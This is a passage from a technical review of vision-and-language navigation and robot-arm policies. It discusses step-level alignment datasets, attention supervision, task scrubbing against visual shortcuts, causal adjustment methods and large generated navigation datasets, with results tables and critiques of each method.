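| Level | Words | Label |
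|---|---|---|
| Sub-instruction to sub-path | "Leave the bedroom and turn left" | A to B |
| | "Walk past the sofa" | B to D |
| | "Stop at the stairs" | D to E |
| Landmark phrase to image region | "the sofa" | A box around the sofa in the views from B and C |
| Direction word to turn | "left" | The change of heading on leaving the bedroom |

These labels show which words accompany a step, but not whether the words caused it. If the corridor outside the bedroom leads only to the left, the agent can still choose the turn from the images alone.

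### Matching sub-instructions to parts of the route

Hong, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2020), in *Sub-Instruction Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation*, argued that agents barely connected words with images partly because nothing in the data taught them to. They cited an experiment in which a modified Self-Monitoring agent succeeded 40.5% of the time with visual information and 39.7% without it.

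Their dataset, Fine-Grained R2R (FGR2R), adds labels to R2R's training and validation routes. A program splits each instruction at grammatical boundaries, into 3.6 sub-instructions on average, and crowd workers mark the viewpoints where each one starts and ends. Hong and colleagues then added two modules to four existing agents. One module limits the agent's attention to a single sub-instruction. The other decides when to move on to the next, and it learns this from the marked endpoints. These are the results in new buildings:

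| Agent | Success: original | Success: with modules | nDTW: original | nDTW: with modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 21.8% | 22.9% | 57% | 58% |
| Speaker-Follower | 29.8% | 34.7% | 54% | 59% |
| Self-Monitoring, without its progress monitor | 40.7% | 42.4% | 58% | 61% |
| Tan and colleagues' agent | 46.6% | 46.7% | 70% | 69% |

The strongest agent gained nothing. It detected only 21% of the points where it should have moved to the next sub-instruction, and it signaled 1,559 shifts over roughly 2,350 instructions. Even if all of those shifts had occurred in successful episodes, the agent would have averaged about 1.4 per success, while an average instruction needs 2.6. Many successful runs apparently ended without the agent attending to the last part of its instruction.

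Some of the benefit of splitting may not require route labels. In *Improving Cross-Modal Alignment in Vision Language Navigation via Syntactic Information*, Li, Tan and Bansal (2021) gave an agent a grammatical parse of each instruction, which groups words into phrases but doesn't link them to places. The agent's success rate in new buildings rose from 45.3% to 49.0%. Enlarging the language network without the parse gave 46.4%, so extra capacity explains only part of the gain.

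For *Landmark-RxR*, He, Huang and colleagues (2021) had people label the longer English instructions of RxR. They used the labels in reinforcement learning, with rewards tied to the local part of the route as well as to the final goal. They also changed the evaluation so that straying from the route at one difficult point doesn't lower an agent's scores for everything after it. They report better navigation on their own dataset, English RxR and R2R.

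### Matching phrases to objects

Hong and colleagues also used FGR2R's labels to locate the agents' weaknesses. They measured how far the Self-Monitoring agent was from the true end of each sub-instruction when it moved on to the next. The distance averaged 2.2 meters for sub-instructions like "head down the stair" and 6.6 meters for ones like "walk past the sink, fridge, oven". Knowing which part of the instruction applies is of little use to an agent that cannot find the objects named in that part.

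In *Grounded Entity-Landmark Adaptive Pre-training for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2023) therefore had people mark the objects and places themselves. Their dataset, GEL-R2R, links 71,467 phrases to 150,183 boxes drawn on R2R's panoramas. A typical phrase has two boxes because its landmark is visible from two neighboring viewpoints.

Their training method, GELA, takes the pretrained HAMT agent and continues its pretraining with three extra losses before the usual training on routes:

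- **Phrase prediction:** given the image region, predict which words refer to it.
- **Box prediction:** given the phrase, predict the coordinates of the box.
- **Contrastive alignment:** make the vectors of matching words and image patches similar. DELAN, from Du and colleagues, has a similar landmark loss but no human-marked regions.

| Losses added to HAMT | Success in new buildings |
|---|---|
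| None | 65.7% |
| Phrase prediction | 65.8% |
| Box prediction | 65.6% |
| Contrastive alignment | 66.3% |
| Phrase and box prediction | 67.0% |
| All three | 69.2% |

The figure for HAMT comes from an earlier publication, but extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since phrase prediction or box prediction by itself added almost nothing. On the separate test set, a version of GELA that also used altered scenes succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 65% for HAMT. In familiar buildings both agents scored 76%.

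The amount of labeling seemed to matter. Success was 66.8% with only the object labels and 66.7% with only the labels for scenes, such as rooms. Cui and colleagues suggest that performance had not yet leveled off. But annotation was expensive, which they give as the reason the dataset is fairly small. Each of the 43 annotators had to pass a qualifying test, and experts then checked the work.

### Letting models write the labels

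Cui, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations*, automated the work with a pipeline called FCA-NIG. It generates an instruction one step at a time, so it already knows which words belong to which step:

1. It divides a sampled route into sub-paths. Successive straight moves form one sub-path, and each turn forms its own.
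2. An object detector picks the most confidently detected landmark at each viewpoint, searching only the half of the panorama that lies ahead.
3. A template turns the movement and the landmark into a simple sentence, for example one that tells the agent to make a slight left turn and head for the left side of a chair. The direction words come from the turning angle, in 30-degree bands.
4. A speaker network rewrites the sentence in the style of R2R.
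5. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, selects the phrase in the rewritten sentence that best fits the landmark.
6. The pipeline joins the sub-instructions into a complete instruction.

The resulting dataset, FCA-R2R, is far larger than the human-labeled ones:

| Dataset | Source of the alignment | Instructions | Sub-instructions paired with sub-paths | Phrases paired with image regions |
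|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGR2R | People | 17,409 | 63,633 | – |
| Landmark-RxR | People | 26,464 | 166,740 | – |
| GEL-R2R | People | 17,385 | – | 150,183 |
| FCA-R2R | Models | 534,810 | 2,519,919 | 5,240,981 |

The researchers tested the instructions and the two types of label with different agents. BabyWalk learns short steps before longer routes, and AFAC adds losses that match sub-instructions to sub-paths. The table gives success rates in new buildings:

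| Part of FCA-R2R under test | Agent | Without FCA-R2R | With FCA-R2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and routes | Speaker-Follower | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| | Tan and colleagues' agent | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| | RecBERT | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| | HAMT | 65.7% | 67.2% |
| Sub-instruction labels | BabyWalk | 43.8% | 46.1% |
| | AFAC | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Landmark labels | GELA | 71.1% | 71.1% |

The clearest gains came from replacing older generated instructions with better ones in agents that didn't use the alignment labels. HAMT gained 1.5 points this way, so AFAC's 1.0-point gain could come from better instructions as easily as from the labels. The landmark labels allow the most direct comparison with human work. Adding about 35 times as many landmark labels as GEL-R2R contains left GELA's success rate unchanged in the validation buildings and raised it from 67.4% to 68.3% in the test buildings. A useful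 control would be to train on the same FCA-R2R instructions with the labels shuffled among the steps.

### Action prompts instead of labeled steps

*ADAPT* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) avoided hand labeling by building a library of action prompts. Each prompt pairs a phrase such as "walk out of bedroom" with an image of a place where that action is appropriate. To build a prompt, the method finds an object or place name in a training instruction and takes the nearest verb before it. CLIP then selects the image along the route that best matches the name. Each image on the route faces the direction of the next move, so it contains evidence of the action as well as the object.

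Before navigating, the agent retrieves up to 60 prompts that resemble phrases in its instruction. One training loss makes the vectors of each prompt's phrase and image similar, and another encourages the agent to use the prompts in order as it advances. In new buildings, the agent succeeded 60.4% of the time without prompts and 60.5% with prompts alone. Adding the matching loss raised this to 61.7%, and using both losses raised it to 62.5%. The prompts therefore helped little until training also taught the agent how their phrases and images corresponded.

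### Step-level commands for robot arms

Long robot demonstrations also lack labels that match words to steps. For example, a whole recording might have the single instruction "Put the soup and the butter in the basket." Relabeling would divide the recording into parts and give each its own command, such as "pick up the soup" or "put it in the basket". The policy would then train on each part with its command.

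Whether this makes language more necessary depends on whether the order of the steps varies. If every demonstrator fetched the soup first, the robot can predict the command from a scene with both items on the table, so the command adds 0 bits of information. If half of them fetched the butter first, the command adds 1 bit about the first reach that neither the scene nor the full instruction provides. Demonstrators should therefore vary the order where the task allows it. The finished robot also needs a person or a planner to issue the commands.

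VLAFlow, a 2026 robot policy that Xia and colleagues trained to describe its upcoming movements, is a close counterpart, although its descriptions are outputs, not commands. Its test with shuffled descriptions is the kind of control that FCA-R2R lacks. GuidedVLA (2026) instead gives specialized roles to attention heads in a robot policy's action network, according to *GuidedNav*.

### Where automatic alignment goes wrong

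FCA-NIG always pairs the detected landmark with the best-matching phrase, and its description includes no minimum score. If the detector picks a chair and the rewritten sentence mentions only a hallway, the pipeline would label the chair as the hallway. The pipeline's template for a right-angle turn to the right is "turn hardly right", which means almost no turn. The speaker network may correct such wording, but Cui and colleagues do not report checking how many of the final labels are accurate.

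ADAPT's nearest-verb rule would turn "Don't enter the kitchen" into the prompt "enter the kitchen". CLIP also recognizes objects better than actions. When Lin and colleagues searched images of stairs for "walk up the stairs", CLIP's top five results all showed the way down. After ADAPT's training, three of the top five showed the way up.

A network can also align its own training data, but this risks reinforcing its mistakes. *KEFA* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses dynamic time warping to match sub-instructions to viewpoints, then trains an instruction generator's attention to follow the match. Because the match depends on the network's own vectors, the attention loss can strengthen early errors, such as placing "the sofa" in the wrong room.

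*GuidedNav* takes more precautions. Its pipeline checks the detected landmarks with a vision-language model. Where a label is unreliable, it omits the alignment loss but still trains on the action. This filtering may favor compact objects over open spaces. In one published example, the step "go down the long hallway" has no accepted image region, while the step that ends at a black chair has one.

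### Attention that matches the labels

*GuidedNav* trains attention directly. It takes R2R's sub-instruction labels from FGR2R and adds a loss at the position from which the model predicts its next action:

L = −log Σᵢ αᵢ

where αᵢ is the attention to word i and the sum covers the words of the current sub-instruction. If those words receive a quarter of the attention, the loss is 1.39. If they receive 80%, it falls to 0.22. A similar loss rewards attention to the landmark's image region, and a separate spatial loss teaches the model about the three-dimensional layout without using any word labels.

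All versions in the next table had the same final round of training on R2R and RxR. The results are for new buildings in R2R-CE. The last column counts every episode in which the agent came within 3 meters of the goal, even if it didn't stop there.

| Losses added | Success | SPL | Came near the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 56.1% | 63.8% |
| Sub-instruction attention | 62.9% | 55.2% | 72.3% |
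| Landmark attention | 62.6% | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Spatial | 62.4% | 57.2% | 68.5% |
| All three | 65.4% | 59.1% | 71.5% |

The spatial loss raised success almost as much as either attention loss, so a gain of about 3 points does not by itself show better language use. The sub-instruction loss helped the agent get near the goal much more than it helped the agent stop there. The gap between the two rates grew from 4.5 to 9.4 points, although a model that tracks its instruction well should recognize the final step. With all three losses, success improved mainly on routes longer than about 8 meters, where the agent has more steps to track.

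The losses clearly changed the attention. A randomly chosen word from the current sub-instruction received more attention than a randomly chosen other word 53.2% of the time before guidance, barely above chance, and 76.1% of the time afterward. The peak of the visual attention fell on the correct landmark in 49.1% of cases, up from 15.2%. But these figures cover only the two attention heads, in one layer, that the losses trained, and the correct answers came from automatic labels. The unguided model succeeded 59.3% of the time, so it either tracked the instruction elsewhere in the network or did not need to track it closely.

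Even if an agent attended to exactly the right words at each step, those words might not determine its action, because later layers can discard the information that attention collects. *GuidedNav* acknowledges that its attention maps don't measure how much each word contributes to an action. The same limit applies to GELA, which also increased attention between matching phrases and landmarks.

*Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Raychaudhuri, Wani and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure that counts how many sub-instructions the agent completes. An agent can still score well without using the instructions if the building makes the route obvious. A stricter test changes one sub-instruction at a junction where both directions are open, for example from "turn left" to "turn right". With step labels, the tester knows where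 the agent's action should change and can check that it follows the earlier steps as before.

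## Weakening visual cues and adjusting for confounders

Even if an agent learns which words describe each step, it may still be able to infer the task from the scene. For example, demonstrators might have used the left camera for every soup task and the right camera for every butter task. Recording more balanced scenes would break the link between camera and task, but a developer may have only the old recordings. Task scrubbing and masking make the visual cue harder to use, while causal adjustment tries to correct for the link statistically.

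### Training the vision network to hide the task

Gerigk and colleagues found that some VLAs follow the camera angle more readily than others, and they introduced task scrubbing. This method adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the policy's visual features, then trains the vision network to make that prediction fail.

At each update, the method averages the visual tokens from all cameras into one vector, and the classifier guesses the task from it. The classifier's weights change to reduce its error, L_task. A gradient-reversal layer between the classifier and the vision network flips the sign of the gradient on its way back. With η as the learning rate, the vision network's weights θ change as follows:

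θ ← θ − η (∇L_action − w ∇L_task)

The update lowers the action error and raises the classifier's error, and w sets the balance between them. SmolVLA normally keeps its vision network frozen, so for that model the method trains a small adapter instead.

For the main test, Gerigk and colleagues used the two LIBERO tasks from their comparison of VLAs and exchanged the viewpoints, so that the view suggested one task and the instruction requested the other. The shortcut rate is the share of these episodes in which the policy attempted the task that the view suggested. The table gives averages over three training runs, before and after scrubbing:

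| Policy | Success with exchanged views | Shortcut rate | Success with training views |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For π0, scrubbing eliminated the shortcut with almost no loss of ordinary success. It was less reliable for π0.5, where one of the three runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. SmolVLA had never reached for the wrong bowl, so its gain must have come from something else, perhaps more accurate reaching from an unfamiliar viewpoint.

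In a second simulator, a robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right, and the background color revealed which side. Scrubbing raised π0's success rate with swapped backgrounds from 0% to 62%. It raised π0.5's from 0% to 39%, but lowered that model's success rate under ordinary conditions from 97% to 57%.

On a real two-armed robot, the task was to place a cup on the left or right target. When the cup's color was the only visual cue to the task, scrubbing raised SmolVLA's success with exchanged colors from 77.5% to 95%. Adding a blue towel to the background of one task made the cue stronger. With the towel, a SmolVLA variant with an older vision-language model followed the cue in every exchanged trial before scrubbing and succeeded in every one after scrubbing. Each real-robot result comes from one training run and 40 exchanged trials, and none involves a π model.

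These tests favor the method in two ways. First, Gerigk and colleagues chose w for each policy partly by how well the policy did on the exchanged combinations, so those combinations were not fully held out. Someone who can set up the combinations for tuning could often record demonstrations of them instead. Second, the cube and cup tasks require only a movement to the left or right, so an agent could pass by memorizing one movement per instruction. Scrubbing may therefore have replaced a scene shortcut with an instruction shortcut in some of these policies. All the experiments used only two tasks at a time, and the classifier requires a task label for every recording.

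### Measuring whether the view or the instruction is in control

Gerigk and colleagues also wanted to detect the shortcut without running the robot. Their action margin uses the vectors in the policy's last layer from which it generates its action. Let h be the average of these vectors when view and instruction conflict. Let c_task be their average over training examples with the same instruction, and c_cue their average over training examples with the same view. Then

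action margin = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

If h is 2 units from c_task and 8 from c_cue, and c_task and c_cue are 10 units apart, the margin is −0.6. The margin is negative when the policy's internal state is closer to the requested task and positive when it is closer to the task suggested by the view. Across 21 combinations of policy and viewpoint difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate.

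Language share compares two changes to the input. The first exchanges the instructions and keeps the image, and S_L is how far this moves the vectors along the line between the two training averages. The second exchanges the views and keeps the instruction, which gives S_V. The formula is

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

If swapping the instructions moves the vectors by 6 units and swapping the views moves them by 2, the instructions' share is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. This share rose too little or even fell in ordinary training, while scrubbing raised it sharply. As with mutual information, a high share does not establish grounding, because memorized movements would also produce one.

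The researchers used the action margin to trace where the shortcut enters, blocking the action tokens' attention to one source at a time, layer by layer. In the early layers, image information moved the policy's internal state toward the task suggested by the view. In SmolVLA, the instruction moved it back in later layers, but in π0 this correction was weak. This difference may explain why policies trained on the same recordings behaved so differently.

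### Why the features still reveal the task

During scrubbing, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, but the visual features still contained information about the task. Gerigk and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on the finished policies' features, and these could identify the task.

Their explanation is that the vision network keeps changing how it represents the task. Whenever the classifier learns a pattern that reveals the task, the reversed gradient alters that pattern, and the classifier has to learn a new one. The same happens to the action network if it relies on the image to identify the task. The instruction identifies the task in the same way throughout training, so it becomes the easier signal to use. If this is right, later fine-tuning without scrubbing might bring the shortcut back, because the visual features would again be stable enough to learn from.

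Gerigk and colleagues also tried to make the policy look less at the images by adding a penalty equal to the average attention from action tokens to image tokens. For SmolVLA, this worked nearly as well as scrubbing, with a success rate on exchanged views of 67%, compared with 73% for scrubbing. It failed on the π models. π0 succeeded 3% of the time and still had a shortcut rate of 68%, while π0.5 never succeeded and had a shortcut rate of 79%.

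An attention weight measures how strongly one token attends to another, but not what information passes between them. Even a small weight on an image token can convey a camera angle. Image information can also reach the action through the instruction tokens, which already contain some of it in π0.5. The penalty raised language share above 90% in every policy tested, which is another reason not to treat a high share as proof that the instruction controls the action.

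### Removing the cue from the input

Masking removes or obscures the part of the input that contains the cue. A developer can drop a camera, blur the background or hide random objects during training. According to Gerigk and colleagues, the AC-VLA method drops the wrist camera's images while the gripper is closed. *GABRIL* (2025) describes another method, OREO, which groups the parts of an image that share a learned visual code and hides whole groups at random.

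The clearest controlled result comes from driving and concerns a different input, the car's recent path. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reproduces another group's comparison of two identical networks trained to drive in a realistic video game. Both received an overhead view of the road, but only one also received the car's recent path. That network predicted the demonstrator's actions better on held-out recordings, with an error score of 0.83 against 0.99. It drove worse, however, averaging 2.94 interventions and 6.49 collisions, compared with 1.30 and 3.38 for the network without the path. Removing the path apparently improved the driving, although the results varied widely between drives.

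Masking requires the developer to know where the cue is, and it works best when the cue occupies a separate part of the input. A developer can easily blur a towel in the background, but a camera angle affects every pixel, so masking it would hide the objects too. Permanently dropping an input can also hurt other tasks that need it, so Gerigk and colleagues kept the images and changed how the policy learns from them.

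### Causal confusion

The driving result is an example of what de Haan and colleagues called causal misidentification, now usually known as causal confusion. In their main illustration, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking often lasts several moments, so the light predicts the next braking action very well, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian.

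The driver's earlier braking causes both the light and, indirectly, the continued braking. A common cause of this kind is a confounder. It makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. In the soup and butter recordings, the confounder is the recording session:

camera angle ← recording session → instruction → action

Each arrow runs from cause to effect. The session determined both where the camera stood and what the demonstrator had to fetch. So the camera angle predicts the action, but moving the camera would not have changed what the demonstrator did.

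De Haan and colleagues proposed finding the real causes by experiment. Their policy receives a list of ones and zeros along with its inputs, and each zero switches one input off. The policy trains on random lists, so one network learns to act on any subset of the inputs. The researchers then try different lists in the environment, or ask the expert what to do in selected situations, and keep the list that works best. For the video game Pong, they summarized each image in 30 numbers, which allows about a billion lists. To keep the search manageable, they estimated the value of each input separately.

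They tested the method on games with the previous action added to the image as a symbol. In Pong and one other game, the policy scored as well as it would have without the symbol. Training with random inputs switched off, but without the search, helped in only one of three games. The method also depends on each input number describing a single thing. When the researchers mixed the inputs together in a simpler control task, the reward with expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

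*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that this approach requires interaction with the environment and was tested in simplified settings with an artificial cue. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary only the starting state, so they don't need to query the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks an input that influenced the expert, but they demonstrate the method on only two small control problems. None of this work involved instructions.

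### Back-door and front-door adjustment

Adjustment tries to calculate the result of an experiment from recordings alone. Causal inference writes do(c) for setting the camera angle to c by hand, as opposed to merely observing it. If z is a recorded variable that accounts for the link between camera and action, the two probabilities are

observed: P(a | c) = Σ_z P(a | c, z) P(z | c)

adjusted: P(a | do(c)) = Σ_z P(a | c, z) P(z)

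The second, back-door adjustment, weights each z by how common it is overall instead of how common it is at this camera angle. In the earlier example, soup was the request in 82% of the left-camera recordings but half of all recordings. If the soup was always on the left, the arm reached left in 82% of the left-camera recordings. Adjusting for the request changes this to 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 50%. The adjusted figure for the right camera is also 50%, which correctly shows that the camera has no effect.

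However, a policy should not act on that average, because it would reach left half the time whatever the request. It should use the action distribution for the current request, P(a | do(c), ℓ). In the graph above, the session affects the action only through the instruction, so this distribution equals P(a | c, ℓ), which ordinary imitation already estimates. Adjustment therefore corrects nothing once the policy conditions on the instruction.

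Rare or missing combinations make this difficult. A developer can give rare combinations more weight by weighting each recording by P(ℓ) / P(ℓ | c). A left-camera recording of a butter task would count 0.5 / 0.18, or about 2.8 times, and one of a soup task about 0.6 times. This has the same effect as balanced scene sampling. But if every soup task used the left camera, the data don't show how to fetch soup as seen from the right. The formula then includes a term that nobody can calculate, and no network module can supply it without further assumptions.

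Front-door adjustment is for confounders that nobody recorded. It needs a mediator m, something through which the input x has its whole effect on the action:

P(a | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(a | m, x′) P(x′)

The formula first estimates how the input changes the mediator, then how the mediator changes the action, averaging the second effect over all inputs x′. Suppose an input produces the mediator with probability 0.8. If the averaged probability of a left turn is 0.7 with the mediator and 0.3 without it, the adjusted probability of a left turn is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The formula fails if the input also affects the action by another route, or if the hidden confounder affects the mediator directly.

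### Causal modules in a navigator

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning*, built both formulas into a navigation agent called GOAT. They treated room types and the direction and landmark words in instructions as observable confounders. For each of 50 room types and 74 keywords, they averaged the features of all matching training examples and stored the averages in a dictionary for back-door adjustment. They treated decoration styles, sentence patterns and habits in the routes as unobservable. For these, the front-door module uses a dictionary of features sampled from groups of similar training examples.

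The results for R2R in new buildings were:

| Modules | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.27% | 64.69% |
| Back-door | 76.37% | 67.13% |
| Front-door | 76.50% | 66.92% |
| Both | 77.82% | 68.13% |

With 2,349 test instructions, each success rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gain from both modules together is more convincing than the gain from either one alone. The combined gain also depends on how the back-door module computes its average. The researchers tried two methods for text and two for vision, and with the front-door module, three of the four combinations had a lower SPL than using no back-door module. GOAT also updated its dictionaries when it reached a new best score in these same buildings, so the scores may be slightly inflated.

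### Intervention or extra capacity

Whether GOAT's modules estimate an intervention depends on what remains of the formulas after simplification. For back-door adjustment, the network should average f(x, z) over the confounders. GOAT assumes that f is a sum of two parts, so the average becomes

f_x(x) + E_z[f_z(z)]

The second part no longer interacts with the input. In the statistical version, its weights are the frequencies of each z in the training data, so it is the same vector for every input. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Causality-based Cross-Modal Representation Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, which describes CausalVLN, a closely related agent. Adding a constant vector requires no theory of confounding, since an ordinary layer can learn to do it. Yet GOAT's best version used this method for vision, and removing it cut success by 1.81 points. This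 drop more likely reflects differences in optimization or between training runs than the loss of a correction for visual bias.

The attention version does respond to the input, but it gives more weight to dictionary entries that resemble the current features. This weighting is closer to P(z | x) than to P(z), while the purpose of back-door adjustment is to replace P(z | x) with P(z). The CausalVLN paper also notes that this version closely resembles a transformer's standard attention layer. It can add useful capacity and a stored summary of the training data.

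The front-door module has a similar problem. Its mediator is a set of features that the network computes, and its average over other inputs also depends on the current input. GOAT then mixes the original features back in through a gate, which opens a second route from input to action. The network can still perform well, but the conditions for the front-door formula no longer hold.

The choice of confounders is also questionable. Wang and colleagues show that, after adjustment, the word "table" no longer favors particular directions, and they count this as removing bias. But a word such as "left" in an instruction is a cause of the correct action, so an agent that really averaged over direction words would follow its instruction less closely. *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022) raises another doubt, that averaged visual features may not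 properly describe a confounder.

Some evidence suggests that the dictionary's contents matter. SPL fell by about 2 points when GOAT's front-door dictionary came from simple averages instead of features trained for the purpose. A stronger control would keep the modules but replace the dictionaries with random vectors, leaving the number of parameters unchanged. If the gain remained, it would have come from the modules' capacity.

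### Later work on navigators and robot arms

In *CLASH*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025), who had earlier developed GOAT, added the modules to a navigator pretrained in hundreds of additional buildings. Success in new buildings rose only from 64.36% to 64.53% on R2R-CE, but from 30.79% to 35.65% on a version of REVERIE with continuous movement. They suggest that the R2R-CE gain was small because the pretrained weights already generalized well and the agent lacked a speaker to vary its instructions. Varied training may have already broken the misleading links, but the gain might also be small because extra capacity helps a well-trained network less.

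For robot arms, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, compare π0.5's prediction with one made after masking the instruction, much as CAG does. They split the ordinary prediction into a part that points in the same direction as the masked prediction and a part at right angles to it, v⊥. The robot then follows

v_new = v_with + γ v⊥

with γ set to 2. In the earlier butter example, the arm would move 4 cm left without an instruction and 1 cm left with one. Both movements lie on the same line, so v⊥ is zero and the arm still moves 1 cm toward the soup. The formula strengthens movement in other directions but never reduces the habitual one. CAG could reverse the movement in that example.

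A second component removes directions in the visual features that vary more when the instruction is absent. This isolates the confounder only if task information and misleading information lie in separate directions and the misleading directions are the ones whose variation grows most. A target's location could also vary more without an instruction, and the method would then remove information the robot needs.

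On LIBERO, the two components together raised success from 97.0% to 98.5%. The real-robot gains were much larger. Across four tasks with 100 trials each, success rose from 71.0% to 90.8% in familiar settings and from 23.5% to 75.8% in unfamiliar ones, such as a table with a new checkered background. This is strong evidence of better held-out performance but weaker evidence of instruction sensitivity, because a policy can cope better with a new background without responding more to its instruction.

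Researchers could use a simulator to test directly whether any of these methods estimates the effect of an intervention. They would move the camera while keeping the objects and the instruction the same, and record the correct action from each angle. A policy that had adjusted for the camera would choose the correct action at every angle, including in combinations of angle and instruction that were missing from its training data. Repeating the test with a different instruction would show whether the policy had become insensitive to the instruction as well as the camera angle.

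## Deciding between targeted remedies and more synthetic data

A developer can generate far more data instead of changing how the agent trains. A program traces routes through hundreds of extra buildings, and a model writes the instructions. This could make some remedies unnecessary. For example, GOAT's causal modules added less than 0.2 points on R2R-CE to a navigator that had already trained in hundreds of additional buildings.

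More routes could also weaken the scene shortcut directly. R2R's 61 training buildings have about 77 human-described routes each, while ScaleVLN, a generated dataset, averages about 3,800 per building. At that density, routes that start from the same view often lead to different places, so the building alone doesn't reveal which one to take. Adding data alone doesn't have the same effect in robot datasets. Chen and colleagues found that more demonstrations in the original scenes did little to help with position swaps, and Open X-Embodiment remains fragmented despite its million episodes.

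### Three large navigation datasets

In *A New Path*, Kamath, Anderson and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called MARVAL on 4.2 million generated instruction-route pairs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced a second dataset, ScaleVLN, in *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation*. *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) produced the largest of the three datasets by running three rounds of a "data flywheel", a loop in which an instruction generator and a navigator improve each other's training data.

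| Project | Generated pairs | Buildings | Comparison in new buildings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARVAL | 4.2 million | 552 | nDTW on the RxR test set, best earlier system and MARVAL | 64.6% → 66.8% |
| ScaleVLN | 4.9 million | 1,291 | Success on the R2R test set, DUET without and with the data | 69% → 77% |
| Flywheel | 20 million | 860 | Success on the R2R test set, best ScaleVLN agent and flywheel agent | 80% → 85% |

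People succeed 86% of the time on the R2R test set, with an SPL of 76%. The flywheel agent's SPL is higher, at 78%, but the agents see a full panorama at each viewpoint, while the people saw only the view in front of them.

### How the routes and instructions are made

ScaleVLN starts from three-dimensional scans of real buildings and has four steps:

1. A program picks viewpoints and connects those that an agent can walk between.
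2. A network repairs the broken or distorted parts of the images rendered from the scan.
3. The program lists every shortest route that has three to five viewpoints between its ends.
4. Tan and colleagues' speaker writes one instruction for each route.

Accurate maps and repaired images matter as much as the number of routes. Without the new data, DUET succeeded 72.9% of the time in R2R's validation buildings. Adding data from 800 buildings did not help when the maps came from an earlier method, in which 29% of the connections ran through obstacles, but success reached 76.0% with ScaleVLN's maps of the same buildings. Adding another 491 buildings with unrepaired images did not help either. Repairing those images raised success from 76.6% to 78.1%.

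MARVAL's routes pass through three randomly chosen viewpoints, so they are often not the shortest way to the goal, and an agent can't reproduce them just by guessing where they end. Marky, a model trained on RxR, generated the instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. People following Marky's instructions on RxR routes reached the goal 62% of the time, compared with 78% for human-written instructions.

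The flywheel adds a filter. An eight-billion-parameter vision-language model, the generator, writes several instructions for each route, and a navigator trains on them and then tries to follow them. An instruction and its route stay in the navigator's training data if the navigator's path matches the route with an nDTW of at least 0.9, which allows an average error of about 0.3 meters per point. The generator rewrites the instructions that fail, and its own next round of training uses only instructions that led the navigator along the route perfectly.

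Wang and colleagues tested the filter on 783 routes that also had human instructions. They kept the 400 generated instructions that the navigator followed best and compared them with the human ones, using a score that takes directions into account. The filtered instructions scored 30.6, compared with 28.4 without filtering and 28.7 when filtering by how well CLIP matched the instructions to the images.

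The filter can still accept a bad instruction if the building makes the route obvious. Suppose a corridor leads only to the stairs, and the instruction mentions a sofa that isn't there. The navigator reaches the stairs anyway, so the filter accepts the instruction. A useful control is to give the navigator an unrelated instruction from the same starting point. If it still takes the original route, its earlier success is weak evidence that the original instruction was correct.

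### More buildings, more routes or better instructions

In one set of experiments, Wang and colleagues varied the number of buildings and the number of generated routes separately:

| Added buildings | Generated routes | Success in new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.9% |
| 200 | 700,000 | 74.8% |
| 400 | 700,000 | 75.2% |
| 800 | 700,000 | 76.3% |
| 800 | 1.4 million | 76.0% |
| 800 | 2.9 million | 76.6% |

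Quadrupling the buildings added 1.4 points, and quadrupling the routes within them added 0.3. Each rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the ranking of buildings above routes is tentative. But the data clearly helped, even though the instructions were poor. ScaleVLN's 4.9 million instructions contain only 172 different words, compared with 3,063 in R2R's 14,000. Much of the benefit probably came from training on more places and routes.

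Better instructions also help. Wang and colleagues compared the flywheel's instructions with an older generated set, using the same number per route. With one instruction per route, the success rate was 73.9% for the flywheel's instructions and 71.9% for the older set. With six, it was 76.9% and 72.8%. An agent that ignored language would not have benefited, so this is indirect evidence that the navigator learned from the content of the instructions.

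The filter contributed less than the headline gain suggests. In the validation buildings, success was 78.6% with earlier generated data and 82.4% after the flywheel's first round, before the navigator had filtered any data. The second and third rounds raised it to 83.6% and 84.4%. Both rounds also started from the previous round's weights, so longer training may explain part of the last 2 points.

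### Smaller gains in recent systems

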